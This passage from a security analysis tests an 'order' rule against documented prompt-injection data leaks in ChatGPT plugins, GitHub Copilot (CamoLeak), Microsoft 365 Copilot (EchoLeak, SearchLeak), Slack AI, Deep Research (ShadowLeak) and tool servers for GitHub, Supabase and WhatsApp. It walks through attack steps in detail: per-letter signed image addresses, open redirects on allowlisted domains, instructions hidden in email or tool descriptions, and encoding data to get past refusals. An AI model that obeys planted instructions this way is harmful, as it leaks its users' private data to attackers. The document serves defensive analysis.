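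The narrow version would have stopped this leak at event 4 if the monitor treated the mailbox as secret and opening a web page as a send. Neither is certain, because labeling the whole mailbox secret would block browsing after any look at the mail, and a monitor that classifies tools by name would probably treat WebPilot as read-only.

Zapier's own fix was to ask the user for confirmation. The user has to confirm while logged in to Zapier, because planted instructions could make ChatGPT open a confirmation link shown in the chat.

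Other plugin leaks still relied on images. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, WebPilot loads a malicious page, and a password the user typed earlier then leaks through an image. The trace contains a tool call, but that call only fetches the attacker's text, so the narrow version of the rule would block nothing.

An image address holds a limited amount of text. In September 2023, Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* described a way around this limit. The planted instructions asked ChatGPT to document the conversation with any available plugin, which could produce a document, a diagram or a video with the conversation in its subtitles. The plugin returned a link to the result, and ChatGPT put the link in an image address. The attacker needed this link to find the result. The narrow version would have allowed this too, because the conversation was already in the context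 and no tool call had read it. The wide version would have refused the plugin call if the plugin's maker counted as an outsider, and the image request otherwise.

The rule does worst against a plugin named Chat with Code, which could act on a user's GitHub account. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, a web page got ChatGPT to make all of the user's private code repositories public. Making them public is a send, because anyone can then read the code, but the model didn't need to read the code first. The wide version of the rule would have refused the change only if the conversation happened to count as secret already. OpenAI removed the plugin because it acted without asking the user, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. A confirmation prompt would have been the better defence.

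### CamoLeak

In June 2025, a researcher at the security firm Legit Security found a leak in the Copilot Chat built into GitHub's website. GitHub's strict content security policy already blocked images from outside servers. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains how the attack got past it.

People often want to show outside images on their GitHub project pages, so GitHub provides a proxy, Camo, that fetches such images on the browser's behalf. GitHub replaces the address of each outside image with a Camo address that includes a cryptographic signature. Camo rejects addresses without a valid signature, so a model can't get it to fetch a new address with a secret in it. The researcher therefore prepared the addresses in advance:

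1. The attacker has GitHub sign one image address for each letter and symbol. All of them lead to the attacker's server, which returns a transparent pixel.
2. The attacker submits a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Its description contains a hidden comment with instructions and the list of signed addresses.
3. A user with access to private code asks Copilot to explain the pull request, and the hidden comment enters the context.
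4. Copilot follows the instructions and retrieves private material, using the user's access rights.
5. Copilot writes this material into its answer as a row of invisible images, one for each character.
6. The browser requests the images from Camo, and Camo requests them from the attacker's server. The order of the requests spells out the secret.

The instructions also had Copilot add a random number to each address, so that the browser would request a repeated letter again instead of reusing its stored copy. The researcher used this method to extract the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. In another test, Copilot searched the user's code for a cloud access key and leaked the result. GitHub had fixed the Copilot flaw by 14 August 2025, when it had turned off images in Copilot Chat, and the leak became public on 8 October, according to OECD's *GitHub Copilot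 Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025).

A filter that checked each address would have found nothing wrong, because every address had a valid signature, led to one of GitHub's own servers and contained no private data. The choice and order of the addresses encoded the secret. The wide version of the rule doesn't depend on what an address contains, so it would have blocked the first image request after event 4, whichever letter it stood for. The narrow version might have detected the read, if Copilot retrieved the private code with a tool call, but it would not have detected a send.

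The rule would stop this leak only if the monitor treated Camo as outside the trust boundary, even though GitHub owns the server. A monitor that judged destinations by domain name would allow the image requests, as the content security policy did.

Tracking the order of events could also be useful in the CamoLeak case. GitHub already labels each repository as private or public. If only private repositories counted as secret, images such as a public project's diagrams would load in the chat until Copilot opened private code. That is less restrictive than GitHub's fix, which removed images from every chat, but it would not protect secrets that the developer had typed into the chat.

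The one-address-per-letter method also worked against Anthropic's assistant Claude in 2026, with web pages instead of images. Claude could open links on pages it had already fetched, so Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and had Claude spell out personal details by following them. According to Willison, the site received the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic fixed the flaw. Each visit was a tool call, but the details came from Claude's memory of past chats. The narrow version would have counted the visits as sends, but it would have counted a read only if Claude had looked up those memories with a tool call.

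### How common is the flaw in 2026?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of chat products leak data through images. Embrace The Red lists dozens of cases since 2023 and describes them as one of the most common security flaws in AI applications. That impression comes from someone who looks for the flaw, but NVIDIA's findings give it some independent support. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the security of AI systems before release, has assessed dozens of applications. In October 2025, the team listed leaks through images and links among its three most significant findings, but didn't say how many applications had them.

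More cases appeared in 2026. In PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*, an image in HuggingChat leaked figures from a financial document the user had uploaded. PromptArmor published the flaw after Hugging Face did not respond to a December 2025 report. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval. Willison reported in May that when the user opened such an email, images in it could leak links to the user's files. The email would not count as a send under the rule, because it went only to the user, but the image request would.

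*Takedown* (2025) found the same flaw in a coding agent's diagram tool. The tool loaded external images without asking the user, so a diagram could leak data just as a chat answer could.

Some products' defences acted too late. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an assistant that asked the user to approve a suspicious address in a document after it had saved the edit and the browser had requested the image. Notion fixed this in January 2026. In SearchLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot leak that became public in June, the browser requested the image before Microsoft's filter had cleaned the answer, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. EchoLeak had used an image against the same product a year earlier. A monitor for the wide version would have to act before the browser receives the image tag, or inside the browser.

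Vendors disagree on whether this is a flaw. When Checkmarx reported an image leak in Copilot Chat, Microsoft replied in November 2025 that it was not a vulnerability because the user had to take several unusual steps and it didn't work reliably. Google's Gemini assistant doesn't load outside images. But when a researcher reported that Antigravity, Google's code editor, did load them, Google classed it as intended behaviour.

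## Would it have stopped zero-click leaks from workplace assistants?

In most of the early image leaks, the user had to open or paste the attacker's text. A workplace assistant removes that step because it searches the user's mail and files itself, and anyone can put text in a mailbox by sending an email. EchoLeak worked this way in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and ShadowLeak did in ChatGPT. The wide version of the rule would have stopped EchoLeak only if it treated one of Microsoft's own addresses as an outside destination. The narrow version could have stopped ShadowLeak only if OpenAI had run the monitor.

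### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Before the model answers a question, retrieval software adds relevant material to the context. The software searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Only employees can use Copilot, so an outsider has to reach the model through this material.

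Ravia's team at the security firm Aim Security found the following sequence:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The email contains instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question.
3. The retrieval software finds the email along with internal documents and puts them all in the context.
4. The model follows the instructions. It picks the most sensitive information in the context and writes an image reference with that information in the address.
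5. The employee's browser requests the image from a Microsoft Teams service.
6. The Teams service requests the attacker's address, which was part of the image address, and the attacker's server records the secret.

The attack got past each of Microsoft's defences along this path. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection, but the email was worded as a request to the employee and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers but didn't recognise a less common way of writing them in Markdown. The page's content security policy allowed images from only about 30 domains, but these included the Teams domain, where one service would fetch any web address it received.

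The attacker also had to get the email retrieved without knowing what the employee would ask. Retrieval systems often represent each passage of text as a point in a mathematical space and fetch the passages closest to the question. A short email takes up one point, so few questions would bring it up. Ravia's team wrote a long email with sections presented as guides to staff onboarding, leave and other common topics, and repeated the instructions in each section. The team didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't report how often.

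EchoLeak still needed the employee to ask Copilot something. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, assume an employee who at least occasionally uses Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, which might suggest that the email's arrival was enough, but Reddy and Gujral's assumption fits Ravia's account of retrieval better. Asking Copilot a question is ordinary use, like Dana's request for a summary, so the attack still counts as zero-click.

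Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft first tried to fix it in April, but more problems turned up in May, according to Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, in Goldman's article. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of security flaws. Microsoft said no customers were affected. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which appears in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none".

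### The rule at each step

| Event | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. The email arrives and the employee asks a question | Nothing to check | Nothing to check |
| 3. The product retrieves the email and internal documents | Finds no read, because the model made no tool call | Counts a read if any of the documents has a secret label |
| 4. The model writes an answer with an image reference | Finds no send | Allows it, because only the employee receives the answer |
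| 5. The browser requests the image from Teams | Cannot detect it | Refuses it only if this address counts as outside the trust boundary |
| 6. Teams requests the attacker's address | Cannot detect it | Refuses it only if the monitor also covers Teams and can connect the request to event 3 |

The narrow version of the rule would not have stopped the attack. Even if Copilot's search had been a tool call, the monitor would have found a read but no send. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, which is why the attack needed an image.

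Under the wide version, event 6 is a send, since the data goes to a stranger. But it happens inside Teams, a different Microsoft product. To refuse it, Teams would have to detect that the address came from a Copilot answer and that Copilot had already read a secret. Enforcing the rule at event 5 is much more practical.

#### Who owns the destination?

A company that uses Microsoft 365 keeps its mail on Microsoft's servers, so it would naturally put Microsoft inside the trust boundary. A monitor that looked up the owner of each destination would therefore allow event 5, just as it would have allowed CamoLeak's requests to GitHub's proxy. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the Teams address as an open redirect, a web address that sends visitors or requests on to any other address. Attackers have long used open redirects to exploit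 a trusted site's reputation.

Ownership is a poor test even without forwarding. Before Ravia's team found the Teams service, it found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company websites. The attacker set up a SharePoint site as an ordinary customer, and the allowlist covered that site because it covered every address under SharePoint's domain. This route was less useful to an attacker only because the employee first had to accept an invitation to the site.

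The monitor could instead judge a destination by what happens to the data there. A server would count as inside only if it neither forwards requests nor lets outsiders read what it receives. This is the right definition in principle, but somebody would have to know how every service on every permitted domain behaves. Ravia describes finding the Teams service after a long search through the allowed domains, and Microsoft had evidently overlooked it.

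A cruder definition, which needs no such inventory, counts any automatic request to an address that the model wrote as a send, whoever owns the server. Event 5 is then a send, and the rule stops EchoLeak. However, once Copilot has retrieved a secret, pictures from the company's own sites no longer load in its answers. This seems a minor loss for an assistant whose answers are mostly text.

Only the wide version of the rule would have stopped EchoLeak, and only if a request to a Microsoft address counts as a send.

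#### Which documents have labels?

Whether the rule would have stopped the leak also depends on which data is labelled secret, because the attack could take anything in the context. According to Ravia, that includes the whole chat history, retrieved documents, and details the product loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. A monitor could read Microsoft 365's sensitivity labels, which companies can already use to stop Copilot from summarising labelled files (Microsoft, 2025). That control is stricter than the order rule because it prevents the read, but it makes Copilot useless for those files.

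The order rule has an advantage when labelling is incomplete. Once Copilot retrieves one labelled document, the monitor blocks every later send, which also protects unlabelled emails in the same context. If Copilot retrieves no labelled document, the rule doesn't protect those emails.

Ravia would put the safeguard elsewhere. To Ravia, the main fault is an "LLM scope violation", meaning that an outsider's email could refer to internal data at all. Willison doubts that this is a new pattern or needs its own name. The order rule doesn't depend on where the instructions came from, so it would refuse the image request even if the employee had asked for it.

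### Reads that left no log entry

To apply the wide version, a monitor needs a reliable record of what the product retrieved. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot is close to this. According to Microsoft's documentation, the log lists the files and emails that Copilot used for an answer. For each one, it can show the type of access, the sensitivity label and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection.

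Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Zack Korman found a gap in the log on 4 July 2025. While testing a product that relied on the log, Korman noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording it. Korman could also cause this deliberately by asking Copilot to summarise a file and to leave out the link to the file. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

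Microsoft told Korman that the full fix would arrive on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but issued no CVE number and had no plans to tell customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) then repeated the test, again asking Copilot not to link to or cite the file. This time the log listed the files Copilot had reviewed.

The gap matters for EchoLeak because the attacker's email also included an instruction never to mention it, so Copilot left it out of the sources it showed. Pistachio tested only requests from the user, so it isn't certain that planted instructions could also have prevented a log entry. But the two flaws existed at the same time, so a company searching its old logs for signs of EchoLeak could not have taken a missing entry as proof that Copilot had read nothing.

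A monitor for the wide version would therefore have to get its information from the retrieval software before the model runs, not from the sources listed in the answer. The repaired audit log can help investigators find a leak, but it would still come too late to stop one because each record normally covers a question together with its answer.

### What Microsoft fixed, and SearchLeak a year later

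Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft responded to EchoLeak by stripping the overlooked kinds of links and images from outside content. They also mention new options to keep outside messages away from Copilot. Accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia wrote that no setting would have prevented the attack, but *EchoLeak*, a shorter page from the same firm, Aim Security, mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email.

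*Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes two of the further controls Microsoft has since added on incoming mail. One is a policy that bars Copilot from using external email, including messages already in the mailbox. The other is a filter that quarantines emails containing prompt injections before they arrive. Like the classifier that EchoLeak evaded, the filter has to recognise malicious wording. The policy works without recognising malicious wording, but it also stops Copilot from helping with any message from a customer or supplier.

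Neither control would have helped against SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that the security firm Varonis made public on 15 June 2026. Varonis's *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that did not require planting an email in the mailbox. Instead, the attacker put instructions in the search query of a link to Copilot's search page. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot followed the instructions, searched the mailbox and put the subject line of an email into an image address. In Varonis's example, the subject line contained a security code.

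The last part of the attack was almost the same as in EchoLeak. The image address belonged to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which the content security policy allowed. For Bing's search-by-image feature, its server fetched the picture from the attacker's address to analyse it, and the request included the subject line.

Bing's domain was already on the allowlist that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft wrote that July that it responds to each reported flaw by looking for others of the same class, but this forwarding service remained available to attackers. Varonis now advises security teams to treat any permitted domain as a possible leak if its servers fetch addresses that users supply. This advice is good but hard to follow for a company with as many services as Microsoft.

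Only the wide version of the rule would have stopped SearchLeak too, and again only if requests to Microsoft's addresses count as sends. Labelling secrets is a bigger problem here than in EchoLeak, because nobody marks the subject line of an automatic security email as secret. The monitor would therefore have to treat the whole mailbox as secret.

### Slack AI and the click that sent the data

The click in SearchLeak only started the attack. In a leak from Slack AI, which PromptArmor reported in August 2024, the user's click sent the data. Slack is a workplace chat service, and Slack AI answers questions from a company's messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* gives this sequence:

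1. A developer saves an API key, a password that one program uses with another, in a private channel.
2. The attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts instructions there.
3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. The product retrieves the private message and the attacker's message together.
4. Slack AI answers with a supposed error message and a link to log in again. The link's address contains the key.
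5. The developer clicks the link, and the browser sends the key to the attacker's server.

Slack AI searched all public channels, including those the developer had never joined, so the attacker's message could enter the context. Its answer cited only the developer's private channel, so the source of the link was hard to trace.

Slack (2024) stressed that the attacker had to have an account in the same workspace, and called the circumstances "very limited and specific". PromptArmor thought an attacker might soon not need an account, because Slack AI had begun to use uploaded files on 14 August and an employee might upload a PDF with hidden instructions. PromptArmor had finished its tests before that date. Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient because public messages are meant to be visible to everyone in the workspace, but this applied only to the attacker's message, not to the key.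 Slack released a fix on 20 August, the day the report became public, and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

#### Does showing a link count as a send?

The narrow version would have allowed all of this, since the product retrieved the messages and the developer's browser made the request. Under the wide version, retrieving the private message is a read. But the outbound request happens only after the developer clicks, and it is debatable whether the agent's output or the developer caused it.

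Showing the link doesn't meet the definition of a send, because the key reaches nobody new when it appears on the developer's screen. If the developer ignores the link, no leak takes place. Counting every displayed link as a send would also stop Slack AI from pointing to any web page after retrieving a private message, even if a colleague had posted the link and the developer was looking for it.

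But if the monitor waits for the click, it may no longer be able to prevent the send. The link may open in a browser that is a separate program or runs on a phone, and Slack's servers control what appears in the answer but not that browser's request.

The click is also a weak safeguard, because the developer agreed only to open a page, not to send the key to a stranger. A person who approves an outgoing email can read it first, but the developer saw only an invitation to log in again. The key was visible only to someone who hovered over the link and read the address.

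A reasonable compromise is to treat the click as the send but enforce the rule before the link appears. Once the model had read a secret, the monitor would remove any links to outside addresses that the model composed and keep those it copied unchanged from a colleague's message. A product that opens links through its own warning page could instead wait for the click and show the full address there. The exception for copied links would still allow the one-address-per-letter method, but each click would reveal very little.

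Microsoft already had a defence against leaks through clickable links in Copilot. A filter removed outside links before the employee could click them, but EchoLeak evaded it, and an early version of the attack used a clickable link that the filter had missed. In its account of its defences, Microsoft lists clickable links, images and tool calls as ways to leak data, and says it blocks certain untrusted links from being generated.

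The Slack AI leak is rated "stopped only by the wide version" if the monitor can remove the link or intercept the click. If the monitor covers only requests made without user action, the leak is rated "not stopped".

### ShadowLeak and the provider's servers

ShadowLeak is the one case here in which tool calls carried out both the read and the send. Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in February 2025, spends between five and 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail account. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, by the security firm that found the flaw, describes these events:

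1. The attacker sends an email with instructions in invisible text.
2. The user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee.
3. The agent reads the mailbox, including the attacker's email and one from the personnel department with the employee's name and address.
4. The model encodes the name and address as a string of letters and digits.
5. The agent opens a web page on the attacker's server, with the string at the end of the address.

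Radware reached this result after many attempts. The model refused plain requests to send personal data, and it searched online for addresses it found suspicious instead of opening them. The researchers then asked the agent about its abilities and learned that it had a tool for opening web addresses directly. They told it to use this tool and to keep trying if the request failed. The agent still left out the personal data in some runs, so they told it to encode the data first, claiming this was for security. The final version worked every time in repeated tests.

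A monitor for the narrow version would refuse event 5 no matter how the model encoded the data or how often the agent tried.

The narrow version of the rule would have stopped these leaks, but only if the mailbox counts as secret and opening a web page counts as a send. The same two conditions apply to the leak through the WebPilot and Zapier plugins.

OpenAI would have had to run this monitor itself. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers and sends the request to the attacker from there, so the request never passes through the user's computer or the employer's network. Radware's advisory *ShadowLeak* (18 September 2025) warns that even a strict list of permitted web addresses on the company's network would have made no difference. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request, but a network monitor would have seen only an ordinary Teams address.

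The employer can still decide what to connect. Radware recommends giving an agent separate permissions and accounts for reading and for acting. The employer could also leave Gmail unconnected when Deep Research has access to the web. Either measure applies the rule crudely but needs no monitor, because an agent that can read secrets then has no way to send them.

Radware's preferred defence is to check that the agent's actions and inferred intentions match the user's goals. That might allow more useful work than the order rule, but it requires judging intent, and ShadowLeak succeeded by making the request look like part of the task.

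Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As far as Radware could tell, Deep Research had no restrictions on destinations comparable to ChatGPT's check on image addresses. OpenAI says that check now also covers Deep Research's searches and page visits. The check lets the agent keep browsing after it has read the mailbox, which the order rule would forbid, but it stops only the leaks it can detect. Radware reported further leaks from services connected to ChatGPT in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed those in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

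## Would it have stopped leaks through coding agents' tool servers?

ShadowLeak ran on OpenAI's servers, so only OpenAI could have enforced the rule. Developers have more control over coding agents. Many of these agents run on the developer's computer, in a code editor such as Cursor or a desktop app, and reach other services through tool servers the developer has connected. Developers can put a monitor between the agent and these servers, where both the read and the send appear as tool calls. The narrow version of the rule could have stopped most of the leaks researchers have demonstrated through tool servers since 2025. But a monitor with access only to the tools' names would have missed these leaks or blocked nearly everything.

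### An issue, private repositories and a pull request

GitHub's official tool server lets an agent read and change repositories on its user's behalf. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a bug report or a request) on a public repository, and the owner may ask an agent to look at it. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes a leak that starts this way.

The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, created a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private ones with personal projects and details about the demonstration's user. They then planted an issue in the public repository. According to Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, it complained that the game's author deserved more recognition and asked for a chapter about the author in the README, the file that introduces a project. The user's agent was Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop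 app, with the model Claude 4 Opus. The calls went roughly like this:

1. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues. The agent lists the issues in the public repository and reads the planted one.
2. The agent reads the user's private repositories.
3. The agent adds what it found to the README, on a new branch (a separate copy for changes) of the public repository.
4. The agent opens a pull request from that branch.

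Anyone could read the result. It contained the names of private repositories, including Jupiter Star, as well as the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak at event 2, 3 or 4. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. With that setting, the attack is zero-click.

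Invariant calls this a toxic agent flow, a harmful sequence of tool calls that prompt injection triggers even when every tool is trustworthy. GitHub's server had no bug, and Invariant argues that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. Willison had worried about people combining several servers, one with private data, one with strangers' text and one with a way to send data out, but GitHub's server had all three by itself.

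### Labels that depend on arguments

A monitor can't recognise this leak from the tools' names, because an agent uses the same tools to read files and open pull requests in private and public repositories. If every file read counted as reading a secret and every pull request as a send, the agent could never submit a bug fix to a public project, because it has to read the code first. The leak would go through if the monitor ignored both actions.

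The tool's arguments name the repository and its owner. They don't state whether the repository is public, so the monitor has to look that up, for example by asking GitHub. The backward formula then becomes:

G(write(w) ∧ public(w) → ¬O(read(r) ∧ private(r)))

Here w and r stand for any repositories. Once the agent has read a private repository, the formula forbids it from writing to a public one. The agent can still read private code and propose changes to it, or work only on public projects.

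With these labels, the monitor blocks event 3, so the GitHub case counts as "stopped by the narrow version". The labels are unusually trustworthy because GitHub uses the same private or public setting to decide who can see the code.

The monitor must still classify reads and sends correctly. If it counted only opening a pull request as a send, it would act one call too late, because the data would already be on a branch of a public repository, which anyone can read. The leak also included the names of private repositories, which the agent probably learned by searching or listing everything the user owns. The arguments of such a call don't identify a particular repository, so the monitor would also have to check the result for private entries.

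In August 2025, GitHub announced a different safeguard, in which its hosted tool server would inspect tool calls involving public repositories for credentials such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This helps against password theft, but not against leaks of private information such as a salary or a plan to emigrate, which looks like any other text.

### One repository per session

Invariant proposed its own rule for the GitHub case, written for Guardrails, a product that checks tool calls. It allows an agent to access only one repository per session. The rule looks for two calls in the same session that both act on repositories and differ in the repository's name or owner. In the notation used above, with a and b each standing for an owner and a name together, it amounts to:

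G(use(b) → ¬O(use(a) ∧ a ≠ b))

The two rules refuse different calls:

| Call | No send after reading a secret | One repository per session |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the issues in the public repository | Allows it | Allows it, and the session now belongs to this repository |
| 2. Read a private repository | Allows it and changes state | Refuses it |
| 3. Write to a branch of the public repository | Refuses it | Allows it, but the agent has no private files to publish |
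| 4. Open a pull request there | Refuses it | Allows it |

Invariant's rule blocks the first read of a private repository, before the private files enter the context. The model therefore also can't leak them by another route, such as an image in its answer. The rule works here because the planted text was in an issue in the public repository, so the session was already tied to that repository by the time the model had read the issue.

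The rule is much easier to set up because it needs no labels for which repositories are private or which calls publish something. It needs only a list of the tools that act on repositories. But comparing names doesn't work for a search across all the user's repositories, so the agent could perhaps still have published the name Jupiter Star. The rule also ignores other tool servers, so an agent could spend its whole session in one private repository and then post the code to a web page.

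The drawback of Invariant's rule is that it forbids all work across repositories. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* describes agents that check a proposed change against shared libraries kept elsewhere, and agents that copy new issues from several projects into a central tracking repository. GitHub also describes how the ten people who build the Aspire developer tools use an agent to turn finished product changes into pull requests for the documentation. Invariant's rule would block each of these at the second repository. The order rule would block them only when data moved from a private repository to a public one.

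Invariant's rule seems the better choice for someone who asks an agent about one project at a time, since starting a new session for each project is a small nuisance. The rule would be hard to use for automation across an organisation.

### Supabase and the tool that runs any query

GitHub's tools at least have an argument for the repository, whereas a database tool's only important argument may be the text of a query.

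Supabase hosts databases for web applications and publishes a tool server through which coding agents can work on them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, relates an attack that the company General Analysis worked out:

1. The attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions.
2. A developer asks Cursor's agent to list the latest support tickets, and the agent queries them.
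3. The agent queries a table named integration_tokens, which holds secret access tokens.
4. The agent adds the table's contents to the attacker's ticket as a new message, and the attacker reads it.

Normally, the database would keep customers from reading the tokens. Its row-level security rules set which rows of a table each user may see. But the agent connected through an account called service_role, to which those rules don't apply, so an attacker who couldn't read the table directly could ask the agent to read it.

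Events 2, 3 and 4 can all go through one tool, execute_sql, so the monitor can't tell them apart by the tool's name. It has to work out from the query which tables the database will read and which it will change. This is easier than interpreting a shell command, because SQL, the language of database queries, has a strict grammar. It still takes some care, because a query can read the tokens without naming their table if it refers to a view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table.

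The query also doesn't show who will see the result. Adding a row to a table counts as a send here only because the application shows ticket messages to the customer, and someone who knows the application has to give the monitor that information.

With this information, the monitor refuses event 4, so the leak counts as "stopped by the narrow version". The labelling is unusually easy because a table of tokens is as obviously secret as a folder of SSH keys. An agent that answers support tickets rarely needs to open that table, so the rule would seldom block legitimate work.

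An attacker who knew about the monitor could combine events 3 and 4 in one query, because a single SQL statement can copy rows from one table into another. Only the backward formula would forbid this, as with the tool that mails a file in one call, and only if the monitor detected both the read and the write in the statement.

#### Letting the database do the checking

Supabase's read-only mode does not need to interpret queries. According to Supabase, the server in this mode runs every query as a database user without permission to change anything, so the database blocks event 4. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) still calls prompt injection the main concern in this mode, because it can steer the model into putting private data in its output. An outsider would need another route to that output, such as a second tool server.

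A developer could build the order rule in the same way, with two database users. The session starts as a user who can write but can't read the secret tables. If the agent needs a secret, the software switches to a user who can read everything but can't write, and never switches back. This setup is Schneider's two-state automaton, with the database as the monitor. It also blocks the combined statement, since neither user can both read secrets and write. It would not prevent leaks from a database with functions that contact other servers, because even a read could send data out.

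Supabase reported no customer leaks through its tool server as of September 2025. It found that it could reduce the risk, but not remove it, by wrapping query results in warnings to the model and having another model look for dangerous content. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data (the live data of real users). This is sound, but Supabase concedes that many people who build applications with AI have only one database and develop directly on it.

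### WhatsApp and the new phone number

In the GitHub and Supabase cases, the attacker's text was in data that the agent read. A tool server can also supply the text itself, in the descriptions of its tools. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which Cursor had two servers connected, a trustworthy one for WhatsApp and one that belonged to the attacker:

1. The attacker's server offers a tool that returns a fun fact, and the user approves it. The next time the server starts, it gives the tool a new description, which contains instructions about WhatsApp.
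2. The agent lists the user's chats with the WhatsApp tool.
3. The user asks the agent to send a message. The agent sends it to the attacker's number instead, with the chat history attached.

The agent doesn't have to call the fun-fact tool for the attack to work, because the tool's description is in the context from the start. The trace therefore contains only calls to the trustworthy server, first a read and then a send.

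Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the prompt showed a raw phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The chat history came after a long run of spaces, which put it far to the right in a box without a visible scrollbar. A monitor doesn't depend on how much of the message is visible to the user.

The rule's usability here depends on who counts as an outsider. Strictly, everyone does, because a message from one friend is not meant for another. The agent could then never answer a message after reading it, which would defeat the purpose of connecting it to WhatsApp. A more practical monitor would treat people in the user's address book as insiders and block messages to any other number. If the monitor did this and the chats were labelled secret, the leak would count as "stopped by the narrow version".

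The boundary must come from the address book, not the list of recent chats. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs used no malicious server and only sent the user a WhatsApp message. When the agent listed the chats, it read the planted text in that message along with the user's private data, and it later sent the user's contacts to the attacker. Anyone who sends such a message appears in the list of chats, so a monitor that trusted everyone on the list would trust the attacker.

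This experiment was slightly harder for the researchers, who had to make their message look like the end of one entry in the tool's result. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. The verdict is the same as for the first experiment because the calls come in the same order.

### The calculator that received a private key

An earlier demonstration needed no messaging tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning" for instructions hidden in a tool's description, and tested it with a tool that supposedly adds two numbers. The tool also takes a third argument, a text field for a side note.

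1. The user asks Cursor's agent to add two numbers.
2. Following the description, the agent reads a settings file, which may contain passwords for other tool servers, and the user's private SSH key.
3. The agent calls the adding tool with the two numbers and puts the contents of the files in the side note.

Cursor again asked for confirmation, but its prompt did not show the key, even in the expanded view. The user had asked for a sum and saw a request to run a calculator.

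The read is easy to recognise, since both files are in known places, but the send is not. A list of tool names like the one Kekatos and colleagues used would not include "add", and the attacker chooses the name anyway. Looking for suspicious arguments would not help much either, because even if the tool had no side note, the model could turn the key into one very large number and use the calculator to add zero to it.

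The call is a send because somebody else controls the server. The arguments of a tool call go to whoever runs the tool, whatever the tool is for. A search engine receives the search terms, and a calculator receives the numbers. The monitor should therefore treat every call to a server that someone else runs as a possible send. Under that definition, it blocks event 3 and the leak is "stopped by the narrow version", whereas a monitor that judged calls by tool name would let it through.

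Who wrote the server matters more than where it runs. If it runs on the developer's own computer, the side note may travel only from one program to another on that machine. But a server written by a stranger can then send the note elsewhere, and a monitor for tool calls doesn't cover the server's own network traffic. Such a server might not need the agent at all, because software on a developer's computer can often open the developer's files directly. Tricking the model is most useful to an attacker whose server runs elsewhere or can't open those files.

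Under this broad definition of a send, a coding agent that had read one secret file could no longer look up documentation or run a search through anyone else's server. The developer could allow a short list of trusted servers. But as with CamoLeak and EchoLeak, a trusted service may pass data to others, as Slack does when it fetches a link preview.

In a second experiment, the adding tool's description contained an instruction to send all email to the attacker's address. The agent complied, even when the user had named a different recipient. If the user had dictated the email and the agent had opened no secret file, a monitor enforcing the narrow version of the rule would have allowed the send. The wide version would have stopped it only if the user's own words counted as secret.

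Invariant Labs recommends that applications show tool descriptions in full and refuse to run a tool whose description has changed since the user approved it. The second measure would have stopped the fun-fact server, whose first description was harmless, but not the calculator, whose description was malicious from the start.

### GitLost

These demonstrations date from 2025, and both models and products have changed since. In July 2026, however, the security firm Noma published GitLost, a leak with nearly the same events as Invariant's GitHub case. It concerned GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that starts an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. mcp.directory's *GitLost* gives the sequence:

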